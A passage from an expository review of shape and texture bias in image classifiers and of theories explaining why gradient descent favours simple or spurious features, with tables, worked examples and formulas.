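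| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 64.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A patch of 9 by 9 pixels covers less than 0.2% of an image 224 pixels wide, yet a network restricted to such patches picks the right class out of 1,000 for almost half of the test images. This is strong evidence for the first part of the claim, that a network can greatly reduce its training error by using small local cues. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because a ResNet-50 need not work like a BagNet, and its accuracy is 12 points higher than the best BagNet's, which suggests that it also uses larger structures.

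### Augmentation, architecture and scale

In 2020, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith investigated the causes of texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cite them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* for the finding that how engineers crop and blur the training images affects shape bias more than the network's architecture does. This agrees with the result for stylised images. Blurring some of the training images makes fine texture a less reliable cue, so minimising training error favours the use of shape more.

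Early studies of vision transformers, from 2021, reported that they were less biased towards texture than convolutional networks. This may be because transformers can compare distant parts of an image from the first layer. Later measurements show no clean division between the two families. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CMT-B, a transformer with some convolutional layers, had a shape bias of 30%, compared with 50% for the purely convolutional Inception V3.

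Some much larger models come closer to the human shape bias of 96%. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 60% for a large OpenCLIP transformer, which had learned to match web images with their captions. They also cite a figure of 99% for Imagen, a text-to-image model that researchers had adapted to classify images. The researchers who obtained that figure in 2023 suggested that learning to generate images might lead to more human-like vision.

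Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they blurred or shrank the test images for OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the change. They concluded that the loss of high frequencies was enough to explain Imagen's score. OpenCLIP must therefore have already been able to recognise many of the shapes, but fine texture had led it to classify the images by texture instead.

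Blurring also made OpenCLIP's mistakes more like people's. Error consistency measures the extent to which two observers make errors on the same images, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. It rose from 0.28 to 0.37 between OpenCLIP and people, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. The researchers note that the human eye and the early stages of vision also filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second. Part of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from differences in how much fine detail reaches them.

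Training with language may also shift networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift on a new cue-conflict test with small images. But a preference for shape does not make a model good at perceiving shapes in general. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading vision-language models were well below people at recognising both shapes and textures. The models did much better on the shapes of familiar objects than on abstract ones, while people were almost perfect on both. More recent models may have narrowed this gap.

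### Three alleged faults in the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design of the cue-conflict test pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. They allege three faults:

1. *The texture cue contains more than texture.* Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of shape, such as contours, so a "texture" answer may be a response to one of these.
2. *The texture is everywhere.* Style transfer paints the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across the image therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
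3. *The answer buttons showed shapes.* People clicked on icons that depicted each category by its silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

Kim and colleagues found independent support for the first fault. The classes whose textures networks recognised in the cue-conflict images overlapped to some extent with the classes they recognised in pure shape images, as one would expect if the textures contained pieces of shape.

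The icons cannot explain the networks' texture bias, because they were not part of the networks' input. A bigger problem with the human score may be that people have trouble recognising the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Someone who cannot identify a texture has little choice but to answer with the shape, so the human shape bias of 96% is partly a result of unclear textures.

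The comparison between people and convolutional networks is less fair than it looks, because style transfer copies the statistics of a convolutional network's responses, which gives the networks an advantage. Even so, the networks' outputs show that they respond strongly to statistical patterns that many people cannot name.

Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Burgert. Two of the original researchers, Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, co-wrote the 2026 paper by Wolff and colleagues, which still uses the test but notes that its score does not account for accuracy.

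### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to the use of conflicting cues in principle. A cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if the network depends more on another cue in ordinary photographs. They therefore measured feature reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when one kind of cue is suppressed. They chose 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

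- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

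Twenty people classified the images after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They could choose a name from an alphabetical list, which avoided the problem with icons, or answer "not clear". The table shows what share of their accuracy on unaltered images the people and some of the networks kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
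|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the small pieces were shuffled, compared with a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Shuffling barely affects the texture inside the pieces, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

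The same design with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy in the hardest condition, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. The modern recipe involves training for longer and altering the images more heavily, for instance by pasting a rectangle from one picture into another. Extra data did not guarantee the same improvement, as the EfficientNet in the study kept only 24% despite also having trained on 300 million images.

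ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. This is further evidence that the training data largely determine which cues a network uses.

The researchers chose most of the study's photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with the greatest confidence, and added some by hand for three categories. Such photographs may contain several clear cues, so that removing one does little harm. Across the classes of the full ImageNet validation set, a standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more, but the loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected images. Part of the increase may come from having to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 16.

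Shuffling also leaves artificial edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these seams by copying them onto unshuffled images. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on images with only the seams and 7% on fully shuffled images, so the seams lower accuracy a great deal by themselves but don't account for the whole loss. The modern ResNet-50 scored 55% with only the seams, about the same as the standard one. At this grid size, the finest tested, the control therefore gives little support to the idea that modern networks are less affected by seams because their training includes pasted rectangles.

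Another problem is that the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a typical bilateral filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while a 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the difference in strength. They described 800 unaltered images by hand-designed features and found the combinations of features that best separated the 16 categories. They then measured how well any version of the images keeps the categories apart with the ratio

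$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}$$

The damage done by an alteration is the share of this separation that it removes:

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0 for an alteration that leaves the categories as separable as before, and 0.5 for one that halves their separation.

The researchers suppressed texture by blurring the images and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps an image smoothly, leaving no seams. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' ranking. Transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blurring and warping.

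The matching alone may not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main alterations. Warping keeps contours continuous and leaves small parts such as eyes fairly intact, whereas shuffling cuts through them. Blurring weakens edges as well as texture, as the researchers' own check shows. Some of the separation the index measures may also be peculiar to the 800 images used, because the index is based on simple features fitted to those same images, with up to 512 dimensions before the final step. Three alternative measures of separation gave broadly similar trends.

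Whether texture or shape matters more to a standard convolutional network therefore depends on how the experimenter removes each cue. Applying Jiang and colleagues' index to the original bilateral filter and shuffled grids would show how much of the disagreement arises because the two methods do unequal damage.

### Whether local shape is a surface statistic

Even if Burgert and colleagues are right about local shape, their result refutes Jo and Bengio's hypothesis only if local shape is not a surface statistic. A piece of an image 37 pixels wide may contain an eye, a beak or part of a wheel. An eye is part of a cat, like the whiskers in the debate about adversarial examples, so a network that detects eyes has learned something about cats. This counts against the idea that networks learn only superficial regularities.

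Jo and Bengio, however, contrasted surface statistics with high-level abstractions, and a collection of parts is not yet a concept of an animal. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large pieces of each image were rearranged, so it often recognises an object even when the parts do not form a whole. But people kept 97% of their accuracy in the same condition, so recognising an object from a few jumbled parts is evidently compatible with understanding its shape. The result therefore does not show that the network lacks such an understanding.

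A BagNet trained only on 33-pixel patches reaches 64% accuracy on ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled image pieces of about that size, the standard ResNet-50 kept only about a quarter of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 therefore seems to use structures that extend beyond a small patch, unless the seams between the pieces caused most of the drop.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that avoids much of this uncertainty. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model can therefore tell the two pictures apart only by how the pieces are arranged. Its configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both objects correctly. There are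 nine categories, so random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

Across 86 models, scores ranged from near zero to nearly the human level. BagNets scored close to chance, which suggests that models could not infer the answers from the borders between pieces. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size from the SigLIP family, which learns from images and captions, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%.

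These scores may exaggerate the differences in how models process shape. The generated pictures look like black paintings on a grey background, a style more likely to be unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet than to one trained on a huge web collection. Some failures may therefore come from the style of the pictures rather than their arrangement.

The test also shows that shape bias differs from the use of whole shapes. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score. A network can evidently come to rely on outlines instead of texture without becoming much better at recognising how the parts fit together.

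The finding about local shape is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that networks use little but texture. It is compatible with a weaker hypothesis, that ordinary networks recognise objects largely from local pieces. The scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 suggest that the weaker hypothesis does not hold for all recent models.

### How a ratio hides sensitivity

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 8% and 2%. This matters in practice because networks often recognise neither cue in the cue-conflict images. When Kim and colleagues allowed any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as an answer, the top answer from convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%.

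Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents the cues separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. There are 6,000 images, and people agreed much better on what these images showed, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

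For each image, the researchers rank all of the network's class scores and note the rank $r_i$ of the correct class. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of the inverse ranks over the $N$ images with that cue:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

An image adds 1 to the sum if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. The table compares the two measures for ResNet-50s that differ only in their training.

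| Training | Shape bias, cue-conflict test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised and ordinary images together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Modern recipe that mixes images (C1) | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias, although the network became worse at recognising shapes. The modern recipe slightly lowered shape bias but made the network far more sensitive to shape and somewhat more sensitive to texture. Comparing the two networks by shape bias alone would therefore give the wrong answer about which had learned more about shape.

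The results for BagNets suggest that the new measure works roughly as intended. Their texture sensitivity was between 0.72 and 0.80, but their shape sensitivity was 0.05 with 9-pixel patches and 0.24 with 33-pixel patches. More generally, convolutional networks whose outputs depend on a larger part of the image were more sensitive to shape.

The ordinary ResNet-50's nearly equal sensitivities to shape and texture are weaker evidence that it has no preference. Kim and colleagues measured shape on one set of categories and texture on another, and white outlines on black are unlike anything in ordinary training. They also validated the benchmark partly by checking that methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the measured shape preference. If one of those methods does not work, an accurate benchmark would show no change and so fail the check.

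The two tests again give different results for larger models. All six OpenCLIP and DINOv2 transformers in the study were biased towards shape on REFINED-BIAS. On the cue-conflict test, only one of the three OpenCLIP models differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture.

### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that recognising objects by shape makes networks robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced ResNet-50's error score on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. But this training both raises shape bias and exposes the network to a far greater variety of images.

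Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues examined this ambiguity in 2021. Burgert and colleagues cite their conclusion that training on stylised images may improve robustness whether or not shape bias increases. The benefit may therefore come from the variety of the training images. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways and, according to Burgert and colleagues, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation.

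Kim and colleagues found contradictory patterns even for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among 32 ResNet-50s with different training, those with more texture bias on the cue-conflict test tended to be more accurate, but among networks of different designs with the same training, those with more shape bias did better. When they used REFINED-BIAS to compare the 32 ResNet-50s, accuracy rose with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture. These results concern accuracy on the training distribution, so they do not show whether either sensitivity helps when the images change.

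Shape bias can rise as a network deteriorates. When Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the numbers stored inside ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict test increased. A high score can therefore mean that a network has lost its ability to recognise textures, which does not help it classify noisy or foggy photographs.

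Sensitivity to whole shapes may be a better predictor. Doshi and colleagues found that models with high configural shape scores also tended to be more robust to noise and to rely more on the object than on its background. Their comparison does not isolate the cause, because the highest-scoring models also differed from the others in training data and methods.

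## Why gradient descent favours simple features

When two features both predict every training label, ERM does not determine which one the model uses, so the result depends on the training procedure. Theorists have studied gradient descent in models simple enough to solve and found that it consistently favours some features over others.

### Two features of different sizes

Suppose a linear classifier sees two numbers for each picture, $3y$ and $y$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. Both numbers reveal the label every time and differ only in size. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the classifier computes the score

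$$w_1\cdot 3y+w_2\cdot y=(3w_1+w_2)\,y$$

and answers with its sign. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, here $3w_1+w_2$, so a positive margin means a right answer.

Many pairs of weights give a margin of 1. The pair (0, 1) uses only the small feature, and (1/3, 0) uses only the large one. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.3, 0.1), which gets 0.9 of the margin from the large feature and 0.1 from the small one. If the large feature later changes sign, the margin becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the classifier is wrong even though the small feature still indicates the correct label.

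Gradient descent reaches this solution because the larger feature has the larger gradient. With the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, each step changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1, and the features' contributions to the margin stay in the ratio 9 to 1, so a feature's influence grows with the square of its size. This is an instance of a general result that *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites from earlier work. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, converge to the classifier with the largest margin for the size of its weights.

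How well a feature predicts the label is separate from how easily a network can learn it. Katherine Hermann and colleagues called these properties predictivity and availability in *On the foundations of shortcut learning* (2024). Their experiments showed that nonlinear networks, especially deep ones, are biased towards available features but linear models are not, according to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025).

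The result for linear models is consistent with the example above, because each feature in that example classifies every training picture correctly. If no combination of features can do this, the logistic loss normally has a single best set of weights. Tripling the size of a feature then divides its best weight by three and leaves its contribution unchanged. For a linear model trained to the end, the size of a feature matters only when several sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

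### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one feature, the logistic loss also slows its learning of others. A training picture's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the picture's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has raised the margin from 0 to 5, the picture contributes about a seventy-fifth of its original gradient, including the part that would increase the weights on other features.

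*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, a group that included Bengio, gave a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

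$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Making one feature stronger makes the network less responsive to the other. The two linear features above behave similarly. If the larger one has size $a$ instead of 3, the smaller one supplies $1/(a^2+1)$ of the margin, which is a half when $a=1$ and a tenth when $a=3$.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two classes and networks so wide that their output is practically a linear function of their weights. They also demonstrated the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups. The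 network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

If vanishing gradients cause the problem, keeping the scores small should reduce it. The researchers added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs and trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures, so being male was a good cue for dark hair. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.6%, but worst-group accuracy, here the accuracy on blond men, was 40.4%. The penalty lowered average accuracy to 91.6% and raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for the task, and the penalty may have helped for another reason.

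Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Shape matched it in only 75%, because the experimenters had added errors to the labels. In the test pictures, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. But colour was the better predictor in training, so minimising training error would have favoured it even without starvation.

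Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest features are as reliable in the test images as in the training images, a network that learns little else is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training set. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this helps explain why large networks generalise well to images from the training distribution.

### Simplicity bias

Features of real images differ in size and in how complicated a rule they need. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, since positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other. A five-slab feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, needs four.

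In one of their artificial datasets, every example consisted of 50 numbers. One was a linear feature and the other 49 were five-slab features, and each predicted the label perfectly. After training a network, the researchers shuffled some of the features among the test examples so that these features no longer carried information about the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the network did no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither its answers nor its confidence. When the researchers removed the linear feature before training, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

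The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In a further experiment, the simple feature, unlike texture in the example of ships and horses, was less reliable than the complex ones. The linear feature now predicted 95% of labels, while a set of seven-slab features predicted all of them. The networks trained with SGD still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples, even after a search over SGD's main settings. They scored at least 98% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the linear feature.

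Gradient descent may favour linear features because their average values differ between classes. In a symmetrical three-slab feature, members of one class have the value 0, and members of the other have −1 or +1 equally often. Both classes average 0, so the gradients for this feature nearly cancel at the start of training, whereas those for a linear feature all point the same way. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, SGD soon makes the weights on a linear feature roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on a three-slab feature, which hardly change from their starting values.

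Simplicity bias could also explain why small changes to an image can fool a network, the puzzle from which Jo and Bengio started. An attacker can change the answer of a network that uses only one feature by altering that feature, but would have to alter many if the network combined evidence from 50. In the images that combined a digit with a photograph, adding the same small change to every image fooled a DenseNet, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

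It is uncertain how far these results extend to photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are simple, and counting the pieces of a decision boundary does not show whether fur is simpler than the outline of a cat. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the use of such artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. It proposes a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

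### When a network can memorise the exceptions

Memorisation can itself increase reliance on a surface cue. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures, and a linear classifier can use three kinds of numbers:

- a core feature, which always indicates the correct label but is faint, with a size of 0.1;
- a spurious feature of size 1, which is right in 90 pictures and wrong in 10;
- a private detail for each picture, which has size 1 in that picture and is absent from all others.

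The private details let the classifier memorise the training set, but they don't help it classify new pictures. The table compares the smallest weights that give every training picture a margin of at least 1, with and without these details.

| | Without private details | With private details |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature's contribution to the score | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Spurious feature's contribution | 0 | 0.58 |
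| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Margin on a new picture where the cues agree | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Margin on a new picture where they conflict | 1.00 | −0.31 |

If the pictures had no details unique to each one, the classifier could get the ten exceptions right only by using the core feature, which needs a large weight because it is faint. Unique details let the classifier fit the training pictures with much smaller weights. The spurious feature provides most of the margin on the 90 ordinary pictures, and the classifier largely memorises the ten exceptions. It then fails on any new picture in which the core and spurious features conflict.

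Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this cause of failure a geometric skew. They leave out the spurious feature and compare the weights needed to fit the whole training set with those needed to fit only the exceptions without misclassifying the rest. In the example, these two sets of weights have lengths (square roots of the sums of squares) of 7.1 and 3.0. They proved that the spurious feature must have a substantial weight if fitting the exceptions takes far smaller weights than fitting everything, and only a small one if the two are nearly equal.

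The classifier with more parameters fails. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this effect in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). But more parameters don't always do harm. If the core feature in the example had size 1, like the spurious one, it would contribute 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature 0.02, even with the private details available.

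Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a limited time. Suppose the core and spurious features both have size 1, the spurious one is right in 90% of pictures, and there are no private details. The smallest weights that fit the data use the core feature alone. But at the start of gradient descent, 90% of the pictures increase the spurious weight and only 10% reduce it, so this weight grows 80% as fast as the core weight.

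Later the spurious weight levels off near $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx 1.1$, where the large gradients from the few exceptions balance the small gradients from the many other pictures. The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a learning rate of 1, it takes about 100,000 steps to become ten times as large as the spurious weight. The classifier labels every picture correctly throughout training, because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight. If the spurious feature were three times the size of the core feature, the classifier would at first misclassify the exceptions.

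### Smooth functions and fine detail

In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones, and called this spectral bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites their finding alongside Jo and Bengio's experiment as evidence that training favours simple solutions.

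Jo and Bengio's networks depended on high image frequencies, but this does not conflict with a preference for low-frequency functions. Take the row of four pixels from the background section, 9, 4, 3, 4, whose fastest wave is +1, −1, +1, −1. The function

$$f(x)=\tfrac14(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4)$$

measures the strength of that wave, and here it equals 1. It depends only on the finest detail in the row, yet it is as smooth as a function can be without being constant. Doubling the wave doubles the output, and a graph of one against the other is a straight line.

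Suppose the label instead depends on whether an image's average brightness, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255, is odd or even. Average brightness is the lowest frequency in the image, but the label flips 255 times as brightness rises from black to white. Spectral bias would make this rule hard to learn and the fine-stripe detector easy, so a preference for smooth functions does not stop a network from relying on high-frequency image content.

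The size of a feature can affect which image frequencies a network learns first. Suppose a linear classifier could use two equally predictive waves in photographs, one with ten times the frequency of the other. By the 1/f law, the higher-frequency wave would have a tenth of the amplitude and so a hundredth of the influence on the margin. This calculation is only a rough guide for deep networks, which are not linear and can amplify faint patterns in their first layers, but it agrees with Wang, Wu and colleagues' observation that a network learned the lowest frequencies first.

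Gradient descent may not be the only source of these preferences. Lai and Jin describe experiments in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. They also report that Damien Teney and colleagues found a preference for simple functions in untrained networks with random weights, and traced it to components such as the step that sets negative outputs to zero. If the network's design is partly responsible, changing the optimiser would not remove the bias.

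### From class averages to higher-order statistics

The theory suggests that networks should first learn how the class averages differ. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this prediction on real images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They sorted statistics by order, where first-order statistics are the average values of individual pixels. Second-order statistics include covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher orders involve three or more pixels.

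Jo and Bengio's surface statistics are largely second-order, because the pixels' means and covariances determine the average power at every frequency. A network that classified images only by these statistics would fit the strongest version of their hypothesis.

Belrose and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks and transformers on ordinary image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and tested them at many points during training. In one test, they edited images of one class to have the low-order statistics of another. For example, they adjusted each pixel across pictures of dogs so that its range of values matched that of the same pixel in pictures of goldfish. To a person, an edited picture still showed a dog, with slightly redder fur. The researchers then counted how often a network assigned the edited images to the class that supplied the statistics, which a network that ignored the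 edit would almost never do.

On CIFAR-10, the share of edited images given the new class peaked after 512 training steps for edits that matched the values of single pixels. For edits that matched averages and covariances together, it peaked after 1,024 steps, when the convolutional network ConvNeXt gave the new class for more than 40% of the images, compared with 10% for guessing. Both peaks came within the first 2% of the full 65,536-step training run.

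In the other test, the researchers generated images that had the averages and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like airplanes or frogs, but early in training, networks classified many of them as the intended class. On some datasets, some networks even did better on images made by drawing every pixel independently than on real test images. Accuracy on the generated images later fell, often below chance. Network size made little difference.

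These results support Jo and Bengio insofar as networks pass through a stage in which simple statistics largely determine their answers, even when a person sees a different object. They count against the stronger claim that networks never get beyond such statistics, because the trained networks had become much less sensitive to them. But higher-order statistics need not be abstract. The texture of fur also involves relations among many pixels, so a network could progress from using covariances to using textures without learning the shape of a cat.

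Language models go through a similar sequence. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that matched real text only in how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurred. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between about 64 and 256 training steps and then rose. On text that also matched the frequencies of pairs of tokens, the low point came later. After about 1,000 steps the loss began to fall again, which the researchers attribute to the models' growing ability to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

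### A proof for the XOR problem

Many proofs about shortcuts treat the network as practically linear or alter the training procedure. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids both simplifications for a network with one hidden layer. Each input in the model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, called the minority group. All other numbers are random.

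Training with the logistic loss and new examples at every step then goes through the following stages:

1. Within a very short time, the shortcut weight of each hidden unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the unit pushes the score towards the answer that the shortcut indicates.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow in proportion to their current size, but each step adds a further amount to the shortcut weights that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic terms.
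3. The shortcut produces large margins on the majority of examples. Their gradients shrink, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

The last stage resembles gradient starvation, but in a network that is not close to linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds even after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

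The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\ln d$, so the exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share of exceptions, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but kept the shortcut in separate units.

To explain the recovery, the researchers analysed an idealised single unit. Its shortcut weight stops growing when the margin on the majority reaches $\gamma=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. At that point the exceptions still have gradients large enough to strengthen the XOR weight, which grows exponentially at the rate

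$$R=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma$$

If the XOR weight starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05, it overtakes the shortcut after about 370 further steps when 10% of the examples are exceptions. With 1% it takes about 1,700 steps, and with 0.1% about 11,400. In this simplified model, the XOR weight eventually overtakes the shortcut even when exceptions are rare, but a training run may end first. There is still no full proof for a fixed share of exceptions.

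### When more data changes the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the choice of feature through data compression. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ training images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first describe a model that predicts the labels and then send the corrections. The total cost in bits is

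$$\text{cost}(N)=L+N\,h$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's description and $h$ is the average number of bits needed to correct its prediction for one image. The researchers propose that a trained network tends to use the feature with the lowest total cost.

A shortcut with a short description is cheapest for small $N$. A more complex feature becomes cheaper once its better predictions have paid for its longer description, at

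$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}}-h_{\text{complex}}}$$

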